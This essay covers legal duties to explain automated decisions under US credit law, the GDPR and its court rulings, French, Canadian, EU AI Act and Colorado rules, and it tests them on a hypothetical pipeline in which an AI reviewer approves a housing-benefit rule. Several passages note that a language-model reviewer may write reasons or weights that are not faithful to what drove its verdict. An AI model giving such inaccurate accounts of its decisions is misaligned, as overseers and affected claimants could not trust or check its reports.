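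Barocas and colleagues first question the assumption that a change in a factor corresponds to something a person can do. A lender might tell an applicant that her income is too low. She finds a better-paid job, which raises her income but resets her length of employment to zero, and the lender refuses her again. If she had waited for a raise, both factors would have improved. As a partial answer, Wachter and colleagues had suggested calculating changes in income and career together, so that the explanation describes a realistic situation, and offering several explanations instead of one. Barocas and colleagues reply that a lender can only tailor its advice in this way if it knows a great deal about the applicant's life, so it would have to invade her privacy to respect her autonomy.

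A second assumption is that a lender can put different factors on a common scale using only its own data. One lender's data might make a year in the same job equivalent to $5,000 of income, and another's might make it $10,000, so they would give the same applicant different advice. This is a serious problem for counterfactual explanations, which depend on knowing which change is smallest. It seems less serious for the two official methods when a lender applies them to a scorecard, because points are already a common scale. Shapley values also share a scale, since they are all in units of the model's output. Even so, equal gaps in points can take very different amounts of effort to close. The scorecard applicant could pay down her card this month but can only wait for her time at address to grow.

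Explanations also tend to leave out the rest of a person's life. Someone who needs a job with better health insurance will not stay in his current job to increase his length of employment. If the letter giving the reasons never mentioned length of employment, he may change jobs without realising that it affects his credit.

The last assumption concerns the model. Lenders retrain their models, so an applicant who follows the advice may face a different model when she returns. Wachter and colleagues proposed that the law should treat a counterfactual explanation as a promise the lender must honour. A model may also give better scores to people with two to four years in a job than to those with five or more, so the reason "length of employment" could mean too short or too long. Some lenders prevent this by constraining the model so that risk moves in only one direction as a factor rises. Many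 decisions also set an interest rate, so advice on how to qualify for an expensive loan may be useless to someone who would accept only a cheap one.

Barocas and colleagues think these gaps give the lender a new kind of power, because it must choose what to highlight and can do so in its own interest. With the scorecard, for example, a lender that would rather not draw attention to one factor may have a lawful method that leaves it out. Showing applicants more explanations, or letting them try out changes in an interactive tool, would reduce that power but would also gradually reveal the model, which lenders want to keep secret.

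Much of this criticism treats the list as advice, which is only one of its uses. *A United States Fair Lending Perspective on Machine Learning* describes the notices as part of a wider framework that lets people act on decisions based on inaccurate data. An applicant who spots such an error does not need to know how the model works or whether it will change next month. Barocas and colleagues themselves see another advantage of principal reasons. A counterfactual explanation is built around whatever is easiest to change, so it may conceal that the decision depended mostly on something the applicant cannot change, such as race. A list of principal reasons should include that factor.

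Most of the objections don't undermine these uses, but the uses depend on the list including the right factor. The choice of baseline and the treatment of joint effects are therefore a bigger threat to them than questions about what applicants can do with the advice.

### Models without a fixed list of factors

Every method described so far starts from a fixed list of factors and a value for each. A language model that reads a file and writes "approved" takes in text instead, so someone has to decide whether a "factor" is a word, a sentence, a table or a whole document before calculating anything. Grouping matters even in credit models. Sudjianto and Burakov treat card balance, limit and percentage used as one factor, because the percentage is calculated from the other two, and they point out that a group's Shapley value does not generally equal the sum of its members' values.

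A lender calculates its reasons from the scoring model, whereas an AI reviewer writes its reasons with no calculation linking them to the factors that influenced its decision. Researchers therefore have to test separately whether the stated reasons reflect those factors.

The city in the housing-benefit example could still attempt a calculation by dividing the reviewer's file into the test results, the cost estimate, the withdrawal plan and the note about self-employed claimants. It could run the reviewer many times on each of the 16 possible combinations and record how often it approves. The city would also have to decide what to put in place of a missing part. Deleting the test results shows whether the reviewer would approve the rule without evidence, while replacing the 2% with 6% shows whether it would approve a worse rule. A lender can use applicants who just passed as a reference,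 but a plan the reviewer narrowly rejected might differ from this one in every respect. If the 2% also appears in the cost estimate, deleting it from the test results may change nothing, just as removing one of two problems leaves an either-or penalty in place.

The note about self-employed claimants could at least get a value, which the credit standard would never require. A clearly negative value would show that the objection counted against the plan. A zero value would be much harder to interpret, because the reviewer might never have received the note, might have ignored it, or might have decided that the savings outweighed it.

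## "Meaningful information about the logic involved" in EU data protection law

A US lender must give reasons to an applicant it refuses, whether a loan officer or a program made the decision. The GDPR's duty to explain applies only when software has decided something important about a person without meaningful human involvement, but it covers decisions about jobs and benefits as well as loans.

The GDPR has applied since 2018. It binds "controllers", the organisations, including public authorities, that decide why and how to use personal data. If the city in the housing-benefit example were in the EU, the GDPR would apply to it directly, whereas the credit rules would only be an analogy.

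### When a decision is solely automated

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA* after the German credit agency involved, treats this as three conditions that must all hold: there must be a decision, software alone must have made it, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. The effect is easy to show in the housing-benefit example, because guidelines that European data protection authorities adopted in 2017 and revised in 2018 list denial of housing benefit as a legal effect, and a suspension stops the same money temporarily.

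The word "solely" causes more trouble because, read literally, it would let a controller escape Article 22 by having an employee press a button. The guidelines rule this out by requiring that the employee have the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in 2023 in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had been involved, but the court was not convinced that their part had been much more than symbolic. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Uber was also fined €825 million over Article 22 decisions.

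Adding an AI reviewer does not take a decision outside Article 22. If one model proposes to suspend a claim and a second model checks the proposal, the decision still involves no human.

In *SCHUFA*, the Court read the "right" in Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. A controller may take a solely automated decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. If the controller relies on a contract or consent, the person must at least be able to have a human intervene, express her point of view and contest the decision. The Court held that a national law authorising automated decisions must provide the same rights. A benefits office would normally rely on such a law. If no law covers the suspensions, they are probably unlawful however well the city explains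 them.

The duty to explain comes from three other articles. Article 13 applies when a controller collects data from the person, Article 14 when it obtains the data elsewhere, and Article 15 when she asks for access, which the controller normally has a month to answer. All three require the controller to disclose that it makes automated decisions, provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", and describe the significance and envisaged consequences for her. These duties apply "at least" to decisions under Article 22, so a controller that can show it is outside Article 22 can usually avoid explaining its logic as well, as SCHUFA tried to do.

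### The gap in protection in *SCHUFA*

SCHUFA sells lenders scores that estimate how likely people are to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman the judgment calls OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights, claiming they were trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

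If SCHUFA was right, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from anyone. The agency knew how it had calculated the score but claimed it had made no decision. The bank had made a decision, but banks generally do not know how agencies calculate their scores, so it could not have explained the logic even if the law required it to. The Court called this a "lacuna in legal protection". It can arise whenever one company scores a person and another acts on the score.

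The Court closed the gap by holding that producing the score was itself a decision, provided the lender "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that a bank almost always refused the loan when the score was too low.

It is unclear how strongly a score must influence the decision, because the Court accepted "almost all cases" as enough but set no lower limit. The German court's finding also concerned only low scores. A bank could refuse nearly everyone with a low score and still look carefully at everyone with a high one, so a score may decide refusals but not approvals.

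### A reviewer whose verdict another system follows

The Court's reasoning carries over to some AI reviewers. Suppose a pipeline has a planning model that proposes actions each concerning one person, such as "suspend this tenant's payment", an AI reviewer that approves or rejects each proposal, and a system that carries out the approved ones. That system always follows the reviewer's verdict, so it draws on the verdict even more strongly than the banks drew on SCHUFA's scores. The approval would then be a decision under Article 22, and the tenant could ask for the logic behind it. The pipeline's operator could not avoid this by calling the approval a preparatory step, because the Court rejected that description of SCHUFA's score.

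The gap in protection is smaller if the city runs all three systems itself, because a single controller then holds all the information. The city cannot refuse to explain on the ground that its payment software never received the reviewer's reasons. The gap could widen if the city bought verdicts from an outside company and received only the word "approved". If the company handles the data only on the city's behalf, the city remains responsible for the explanation and needs access to the reviewer's workings, which its contract may not provide. If the company is itself a controller, as SCHUFA was, it owes the tenant an explanation directly.

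*SCHUFA* does not extend so easily to the approval of a general rule. The bank used a score about OQ to make a decision about her. The reviewer in the housing-benefit example approved a rule that was not about any individual, and the approval did not affect a tenant until the city applied the rule to her claim.

A tenant's lawyer could reply that the executing system applies the rule without exception, so the approval determined in advance the outcome of every claim that fits it. This fairly describes cause and effect, but the Court was worried that OQ would have nobody to ask how the decision was made. That problem does not arise here because the tenant can ask the city, which made the automated decision to suspend her claim and knows how it did so. But she cannot use this route to find out why the city adopted the rule.

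### The Digital Omnibus proposal

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws that would rewrite Article 22. The proposed wording, which appears in the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), would replace the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a list of cases in which a decision "may be based solely on automated processing". Those cases are still contract, legal authorisation and consent. But a controller could rely on the contract exception even if a human could have taken the decision, which would make it harder to argue that automation was unnecessary. AK Europa, the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects in *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026) that the Commission is abandoning the general ban.

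The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, has changed its position more than once. A draft from early 2026 appeared to drop the changes to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. A May draft (Council of the EU, 2026) amended the article but kept it as a right not to be subject to automated decisions. Its recitals seem to retain the Commission's point that a controller may automate a decision a human could have taken. European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut* mentions further versions of the package in September and October.

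The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own position. Parliament had not done so by 25 October, according to *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (Rijo, 2026). The existing Article 22 applies until the two institutions adopt a new one.

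An amendment to the rules on access requests could affect explanations just as much, since people usually ask for the logic under Article 15. The Commission wanted to let controllers refuse a request if the person abuses their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A tenant who asks how the city decided to suspend her claim mainly wants her rent money back, so the city might argue that her purpose is not data protection. The Council's drafts would instead require the controller to demonstrate an abusive intention, which would be much harder against a tenant with a real grievance.

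The package would also excuse some low-risk controllers from giving people information when they collect data, but not those that take automated decisions under Article 22. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reports that a revised Council text also excludes relations with public authorities from this exemption, so a city could not use it to withhold information from benefit claimants.

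### The UK's rules on meaningful human involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR in its own law after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which came into force in February 2026. The new articles define a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it, a test that EU law leaves to guidelines and courts. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision depended on profiling, meaning the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone. A minister can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

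The Act also now lets a controller take significant decisions by software alone on most legal grounds, as long as it provides safeguards. These include telling the person about the decision and letting her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. The old restrictions still apply mainly to decisions that use sensitive data, such as data on health or ethnic origin.

If a clerk in a British city signs whatever the AI reviewer approves, the clerk would probably not count as meaningfully involved, so a suspended tenant would be entitled to the safeguards, including information about the decision. It is less certain how much information the tenant would be entitled to. British courts may take account of the EU court's rulings on this subject but are not bound by them, because the rulings came after the UK left the EU.

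### The dispute over a right to explanation

The duty to explain an automated decision is much older than the GDPR. France's data protection law of January 1978 barred courts from using an automated profile of a person as a basis for any decision that assessed their behaviour. Public authorities and companies could use such a profile, but not as the only basis for a decision of this kind. The law also gave people the right to know and contest the information and reasoning used in automated processing when someone relied on the results against them. The EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive adopted both ideas, restricting solely automated decisions and giving people a right to "knowledge of the logic involved". The GDPR, which replaced the Directive, changed this wording to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

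Lawyers disagreed about whether "meaningful information about the logic involved" gave people a right to an explanation of individual decisions made about them. The GDPR mentions "an explanation of the decision reached" in recital 71. Recitals are introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret an EU law but are not binding by themselves. Article 22 does not include an explanation in its list of safeguards.

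Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017) argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation* that people had a limited right to be informed about how a system works in general, but no right to an explanation of a particular decision. A controller can describe its system at any time, but it can explain a decision only after making it. Articles 13 and 14 apply when the controller obtains the data, usually before any decision, so they can require only the general description. Article 15 applies later, but it uses the same words and refers to "envisaged" consequences, which also suggests a description given in advance. They regarded the lack of a right to explanation as a weakness in the law and suggested ways to fix it.

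Selbst and Powles (2017) replied in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation* that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it. Its purpose is to help her use her rights, including the right to contest a decision, and a general description will often be too vague for that. They also doubted that explaining a system is separate from explaining its individual decisions. Many models always give the same output for the same input, so someone who fully understood the system and knew her own data could work out why the decision went against her.

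That last argument works well for a scorecard, where an applicant with the points table can add up her own score. It is weaker for a model with hundreds of interacting features, which she might be unable to apply even with a complete description. It is weaker still for a language model, which may answer the same question differently on two runs. The point about purpose does not depend on the type of model, and it is the one the Court later relied on.

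### CK's phone contract

The Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) settled most of the dispute. A mobile phone operator refused the applicant, CK, a new or extended contract at €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her insufficiently creditworthy. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency challenged the order in court, arguing that anything it had not already told her was protected as a trade secret.

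In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled for CK. The agency had given her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally, but she could not tell from this how it had arrived at the score. The ruling became final, but the agency disclosed nothing more. CK then asked the responsible authority, the City of Vienna, to enforce the ruling. The city refused because it thought the agency had already told her enough.

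CK took the city to the Vienna Administrative Court. The court noted that the score the agency had shown her indicated very good credit standing, yet the agency's assessment had led the operator to treat her as unable to pay €10 a month. It saw clear signs that the information she had received was untrue. It was concerned that the right to an explanation would be useless if a controller could give a false one and the person could not find out.

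The court appointed an expert to decide what the agency should disclose. The expert listed four items as a minimum:

- the personal data used to form each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

With these, CK could have recalculated her own score. The intervals would show, for instance, whether the agency gave everyone in their thirties the same value for age. The expert also wanted a list of scores produced by the same calculation rule over the six months before and the six months after hers, so that CK could check the agency's answers. If the stated formula did not reproduce the scores on the list, the explanation was false.

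### The procedure and principles actually applied

The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice whether the GDPR required all this. The Court began by comparing translations. For "meaningful", the Dutch and Portuguese versions use words that mean "useful", the Romanian uses one that means "relevant", and the Spanish and Polish use words that convey importance. The Court held that these meanings complement one another. For "logic", the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles", and the Court based its definition on them. CK was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" in using her data to reach the result.

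The Court then reasoned that the right's main purpose is to let a person express her point of view and contest the decision, and that she cannot do either properly without understanding the reasons for it. This is close to Selbst and Powles's argument. Citing recital 71 in support, the Court found that Article 15 gives "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of the result it produced. The right applies to solely automated decisions, while Article 86 of the EU's AI Act provides a separate right for some high-risk systems.

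The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. The agency could not comply by giving CK a complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation, because she would probably understand neither. The complexity of the process did not excuse the agency from explaining it. The CFPB took the same view in its withdrawn 2022 circular, but the European position comes from a judgment that binds national courts.

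CK also had to be able to understand which of her personal data the agency had used. For credit profiling like hers, the Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept a statement of how far different data would have led to a different result. The Court did not require this kind of statement, known as a counterfactual explanation. Wachter and colleagues had proposed it in 2017, partly as a way to inform people without revealing a model's inner workings.

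If the agency had not given CK the profile it produced for the phone operator, she could demand it under her general right of access to her data. The agency also had to explain why that profile differed from the favourable score it had shown her.

The Court held that trade secrecy does not automatically justify withholding an explanation. A controller that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The Court found this rule incompatible with the GDPR because a member state cannot decide the balance in advance for every case.

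### What the ruling did not give CK

CK won on principle but did not get everything on the expert's list.

| What the expert wanted disclosed | Position after the ruling |
|---|---|
| Personal data used | CK must be able to understand which data the agency used |
| Formula | Not enough by itself, and not necessarily required |
| Her value for each factor | Not expressly required |
| Intervals | Not expressly required, though a counterfactual could reveal part of them |
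| Scores from the surrounding year | No automatic right, and an authority or court must weigh any claim that they contain protected data |

The most important question the Court left open is whether people must be able to check the explanation they receive. The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, so a controller that describes an idealised or invented procedure does not comply. But the Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to tell if the decision was based on what the agency told her. The Court restated the duty to explain and added that another part of Article 15 allows her to check that her personal data are correct. However, the agency could have her date of birth right and still misdescribe how it used it.

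CK had grounds for suspicion only because the agency showed her a good score after the operator had rejected her for a bad one. If the agency had sent her a bad score with an equally untrue account of the weights, its answer would have looked consistent with the rejection.

An authority or court is better placed to check. Data protection authorities can demand any information they need for their work, and a controller that claims secrecy must hand over the protected material. But this route is slow. The order CK was trying to enforce was more than five years old when the Court ruled, and the Vienna court still had to decide exactly what the agency must tell her.

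The ruling also does not require a controller to defend its method. In the terms used for the taxi licence, CK is entitled to an explanation but not a justification. If her address had lowered her score, the agency might have to tell her so, but it would not have to argue that living there is a good reason to refuse someone a phone contract.

### A counterfactual explanation for one suspended claim

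Suppose the rule in the housing-benefit example suspends a claim if the latest month's income is more than 30% above or below the average of the previous three months. Claimants who have sent the city checked accounts in the past six months are exempt. A self-employed tenant has sent no such accounts and reports the following income.

| March | April | May | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| €900 | €1,100 | €1,000 | €1,400 |

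Her average for March to May is €1,000, so the rule accepts anything from €700 to €1,300 for June. Her June income is 40% above the average:

$$\frac{1400-1000}{1000}=0.4>0.3$$

The city's software therefore suspends her claim. Under the credit standard, "irregular monthly income" would be an acceptable reason. A counterfactual explanation would go further:

> Your payment would have continued if your June income had been between €700 and €1,300, or if you had sent us checked accounts in the past six months.

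This gives her the threshold and the direction, which a US lender may leave out. It also includes two possible changes. The smallest change in the data is €100 less income in June, which is impossible because she has already earned that income. The useful advice is to send in her accounts, which she can do. Barocas and colleagues describe this mismatch between data and actions.

She can also use the explanation to contest the suspension. Suppose €300 of her June income was a late payment for work she did in May. If that payment is counted in May, her income was €1,300 in May and €1,100 in June. Her average for March to May rises to €1,100, equal to her June income, and the rule would not have suspended her claim. She might have guessed this from the words "irregular monthly income", but knowing the range, she can show that her claim was suspended because of the late payment.

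A counterfactual can be true and still leave out most of the procedure. The city could truthfully have written only that payment would have continued if she had sent in her accounts. But she would not have learned about the income test, so she would not have thought to mention the late payment. She also would not have learned which data the city used, which the Court requires the city to disclose. The city would do better to name the data first (four months of income and the date of her last accounts) and then give the changes that would have altered its decision.

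### The suspension and the approval of the rule

The longer explanation would probably satisfy the Court, but it omits the 15% error rate for self-employed claimants. No counterfactual about the tenant's own data would reveal that rate either. The invented rule does not use employment status, so the software would still suspend her claim if the city changed her record from self-employed to employed and left her income the same. The rule wrongly suspends self-employed people's claims more often because their incomes vary more.

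A counterfactual about the rule itself would get closer. If the reviewer had insisted on a threshold of 50%, the tenant's 40% rise would not have stopped her payment. But this changes the rule rather than her data, and the Court spoke only of variations in the personal data. The principles applied to her claim include the 30% threshold but not the reviewer's grounds for accepting it, because the city's software did not use those grounds to process her claim.

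The right to an explanation therefore applies to each suspension, not to the approval of the rule. If the city had suspended the 100 claims that the rule got wrong in the test, 100 people, 30 of them self-employed, could have asked for an explanation. Each could have received a complete and accurate answer that did not mention the other 99. The self-employed claimants might have noticed the pattern if they had compared their letters, but the city would not have had to point it out.

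The GDPR standard is still more revealing than the credit standard if the city chooses to hold the AI reviewer to it by analogy. "The rule wrongly suspends 2% of claims" gives a figure but not the procedure the reviewer applied. A description of the procedure would have to state whether the reviewer compared error rates between groups or looked only at the total, and which parts of the file it used. Unlike a lender, a controller has to make clear which data it used, whether they supported its decision or weighed against it. If the rationale listed the note about self-employed claimants, a reader could ask how the reviewer had weighed it. If the note was missing, the city would know to look for a fault in the input or in the reviewer.

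A counterfactual would also make the rationale easier to test. Suppose the reviewer stated that it would have rejected the rule if the overall error rate had been above 3%. The city could check this with a single rerun. A careful reader might also notice that a limit on the overall rate, with no limit for each group, would allow the errors to fall mostly on one group.

Even so, a rationale could meet this standard without answering the objection. The reviewer could list the note among its sources, state that it compared the overall error rate with the savings, and add that it gave the disparity no weight. If this were true, the rationale would faithfully describe the procedure and principles actually applied.

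## Laws that list what an explanation of an automated decision must contain

The Court of Justice told the Vienna court what CK's explanation had to achieve, but did not specify most of its contents. Some lawmakers have instead listed what an explanation must contain. A list is easier to enforce because anyone can see when an item is missing. But lawmakers have to write it before they know what kinds of system it will cover, and several of the items below suit a scorecard much better than a language model.

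### The four items in French law

France's code on relations between the public and the administration covers decisions about individuals that a public authority bases on an algorithm. Under Article L311-3-1, which dates from 2016, the decision must state explicitly that the authority used one. The person can then ask how it worked. The implementing decree, *Décret n° 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (Journal officiel, 2017), lists what the authority must tell her:

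- how far, and in what way, the algorithm contributed to the decision
- the data it processed and their sources
- its parameters and any weights they carry, as applied to her situation
- the operations it performed

The authority must give this information in an intelligible form, but may withhold secrets that the law protects.

These rules apply alongside the GDPR and cover more decisions, because they apply even when an algorithm only helped an official to decide. Forteza, a member of parliament, gives social benefits, student grants and tax calculations as examples in her written question *Transparence des algorithmes publics*. She asked how the national family-benefits fund, which also pays housing benefit, was applying the rules.

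Since 1 July 2020, a fully automated decision has been void if it lacks the explicit statement, according to Etalab (2020), the French government's open-data office. This penalty applies only to a missing statement, so a decision that includes one is not automatically void if the authority answers a later request badly.

The four items fully explain a decision made with a simple formula. The tenant whose June income was 40% above her average would learn that software alone suspended her claim, that it used four months of income and the date of her last accounts, that the limit was 30%, and how it calculated the 40%. She could repeat the calculation on paper. The Court of Justice thought a complex formula would not help CK, but this one is short enough to understand without further explanation.

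### Algorithms that an authority cannot explain

In 2018 the French parliament gave authorities more freedom to make decisions by algorithm alone. An amendment in the Assemblée nationale required them to keep control of the algorithm, so that they could explain to the person affected "in detail and in an intelligible form" how they had applied it. The amendment's stated aim was to stop authorities from automating decisions with algorithms they could no longer control or explain. The example given was deep learning, the technique behind language models.

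A group of senators challenged the law, arguing that authorities would be handing their rule-making power to algorithms that set their own rules. The Conseil constitutionnel, which reviews French statutes against the constitution, upheld the law but set limits in *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018). An authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation, or on one whose workings it cannot disclose without revealing certain official secrets. In both cases, the authority must still explain its decision.

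A language model does not change its own rules between cases once its developer has stopped training it, so the ban on self-revising algorithms may not cover it. The duty to explain in detail is probably a bigger obstacle.

The ban could matter more for the housing-benefit pipeline as a whole. Each suspension applies a fixed formula, which is unobjectionable, but the planning model, the AI reviewer and the payment software together form a system that changes the rules it applies. If nobody at the city checks a new rule after the reviewer approves it, it is doubtful that the city has validated the change. On this reading, the ruling would apply to the approval itself, unlike the GDPR's right to an explanation, but it would require human validation rather than a better rationale. No French court has had to consider this reading.

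### Canada's sliding scale

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds most federal institutions when they use software to make or support decisions about people. A department must first complete a questionnaire with 65 questions on risk and 41 on mitigation, according to the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The answers place the system at one of four levels, ranging from Level I, for decisions with minor effects that are often brief and reversible, to Level IV, for decisions with very serious effects that are often permanent.

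Under the directive's April 2023 text, a department using a low-impact system need only publish a general explanation of common results. With a higher-impact system, it must also write to each person it refuses a benefit or service. The letter must cover the system's role, the training data and the person's own data, the criteria and operations applied to them, and the output. It must also give "a justification of the administrative decision", including the principal factors. The French list and the GDPR require an explanation but no such justification.

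The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to make systems and their effects more transparent, according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) is an earlier draft, and the final wording may differ. Under the draft, departments would publish a general explanation at every level. Above Level I, they would also tell a person refused a benefit the reason or justification for the decision, how officers used the system's output, and the principal factors, described for instance through the "scoring or weights of certain factors".

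Before a system goes into use, the directive's 2023 text also requires departments to test the data and the model for unintended bias and, for higher-impact systems, to analyse the effects on gender and other identity factors. The draft would add to these requirements a summary, approved by a senior official, of how the system's use is fair, effective and transparent. This summary would be much closer to an approval rationale than any letter to a refused applicant, because it would explain the system rather than one person's case.

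### Shorter lists in the EU and Colorado

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lists only two things an explanation must cover. A person whom a decision affects badly enough can ask the organisation using a listed high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*). The right also applies when a human decides on the basis of the system's output, so it covers some decisions that the GDPR leaves out by referring to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The list of high-risk uses includes decisions to grant, reduce or revoke essential public benefits.

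"Main elements" could mean the reasons for a decision or only the outcome. The manual *Enlightenment 4.0* (Sozialministerium, 2025), on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry, notes that the article does not specify what information an organisation must give.

The starting date of Article 86 has also become less clear. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but amendments to the Act came into force on 27 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that they postpone the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some systems, to 2 August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its date may not have moved. But it covers only systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, so an organisation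 could argue that nobody can use the right until the classification takes effect, which for benefits would be December 2027.

Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 lists more items that an explanation must contain, but fewer of them are reasons for the decision. The governor signed the bill on 14 May 2026 to replace the state's 2024 AI Act. It will apply to decisions from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026).

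Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* requires an organisation to describe an adverse decision and the part its system played, in plain language, within 30 days of the decision. The organisation must also explain how to correct wrong data, seek human review, and request the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used.

The 2024 Act required a statement of the principal reasons for an adverse decision, but the new notice need not include one. The phrase "principal factors" now appears only in the definition of human review, which requires the employee who reconsiders a decision to have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the system's output. That information need not include model weights or trade secrets. The person asking for the review has no express right to the same information. Federal credit law still requires lenders to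 give the principal reasons for refusing a loan, but someone refused a flat in Colorado may not learn them. The state attorney general must issue rules on the notices by 1 January 2027, which could narrow this gap.

Only the attorney general can enforce the Act's notice rules, and until 2030 an organisation will usually have 60 days to correct a breach before enforcement. The Act covers public benefits, but it binds "a person doing business in Colorado", so it may not apply to a city that runs its own system.

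### What an operator could supply for a language model

Some items on these lists describe how an organisation uses a system, and the organisation can take them from its own records. Others describe how the system reached its output, which is much harder to explain for a language model.

| Item | Where it appears | Available for a language-model reviewer? |
|---|---|---|
| The system's role | All four | Yes, from the design of the pipeline |
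| Data and sources | France, Canada, Colorado (on request) | Yes for the file it received, but only broadly for its training data |
| Name and version | Colorado (on request) | Yes |
| Parameters and weights | France, Canada's 2024 draft | Not in a form anyone could read as reasons |
| Operations performed | France, Canada | Only in outline |
| Justification or main elements | Canada, AI Act | The model can write them, but they may not be faithful |

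In the French decree, "weight" means how much a criterion counts, such as the points a scorecard gives for time at an address. In a language model, the weights are billions of numbers fixed during training. They are the same for every plan the model reviews, and no one can look up the number for "cost" or "fairness". An operator could therefore disclose all of them without explaining the model's decision on any plan.

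If the operator prompted the reviewer to state its weights, the output might give savings 60% and the error rate 40%. The model generates those percentages as it generates any other text, so although they resemble the French item, its calculation may not multiply anything by 0.6. The operator would get better evidence of the weights by rerunning the reviewer with parts of the file removed.

The term "operations" causes a similar problem. A full trace of the arithmetic would be unreadable, while "the model read the file and wrote a verdict" would be true of every plan. The operator could give a more useful explanation if it changed the design so that the model answered separate questions on cost, errors and reversibility, and ordinary software combined the answers using a published formula. The formula would then have parameters and weights in the French sense. The model's individual answers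 would still lack that kind of explanation, but a reader could see which one decided the outcome.

### The Houston teachers' scores

A US federal court faced the same problem without a law listing what an explanation must contain. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a school district had rated teachers partly by a score for how much their pupils' test results improved. Teachers with low scores could lose their jobs. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores and kept its software secret.

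The US Constitution requires fair procedure before a public employer takes away a protected job. Under binding precedent, this included telling a teacher the cause in enough detail for her to show any error. The judge therefore asked whether the teachers could check their scores. The district conceded that the teachers could not recalculate their scores from the information they had, and their expert had also failed to do so. Errors could come from the data or the code. Even when the district found one, it would not promptly correct it, because recalculating one teacher's score could change other teachers' scores.

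The judge let this claim go to trial. He did not think the teachers were entitled to the company's trade secrets, and wrote that if secret algorithms made fair procedure impossible, the remedy was to overturn the policy. The district settled before trial and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify.

A notice could include every item Colorado requires and still fail this standard, because a teacher cannot recalculate a score from the software's name, its version and the sources of its data. The standard covers only whether teachers can check their scores. The judge rejected a separate claim that the scores were too unreliable to use, because the Constitution required only a rational connection to the district's aims.

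Running a language-model reviewer again is the nearest equivalent to recalculating a score. To do this, the city would have to keep the whole file, the reviewer's instructions and the exact version of the model, which makes Colorado's version number more useful than it looks. If the reviewer approved the plan in all 20 of 20 runs, the verdict was not due to chance, but this would not show that the reasons it wrote were the ones that led to the verdict.

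### The housing-benefit rationale under the lists

If the city applied the French list to the AI reviewer by analogy, the rationale would fail on nearly every item. The rationale does not describe the reviewer's role, name the documents the reviewer received or give any weights. The city could add the role and the documents from its own records. It should identify the documents from a log of the input, not from the reviewer's account of what it read. The log would also show whether the reviewer received the note about self-employed claimants.

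If it had, only a true statement of the weights would show whether the reviewer disregarded the objection or decided that the savings outweighed it. Nobody can read that item off a language model, so completing the rest of the list would not show which of the two happened.

None of the lists expressly requires an error rate, either overall or for the claimant's group. A department could still find the 15% error rate through the checks that the Canadian directive requires before launch. It would have reason to compare groups of claimants when testing for factors that might "unfairly impact the outcomes", though it might not think to treat the self-employed as a group.

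The Canadian impact levels also show a weakness in one of the reviewer's reasons in favour of the rule, which is that the city can withdraw it within a day. The directive's levels depend on whether the effects on people are reversible, and withdrawing the rule would not return a flat to a tenant whose landlord had evicted her for unpaid rent.

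## Adequate reasons in administrative law

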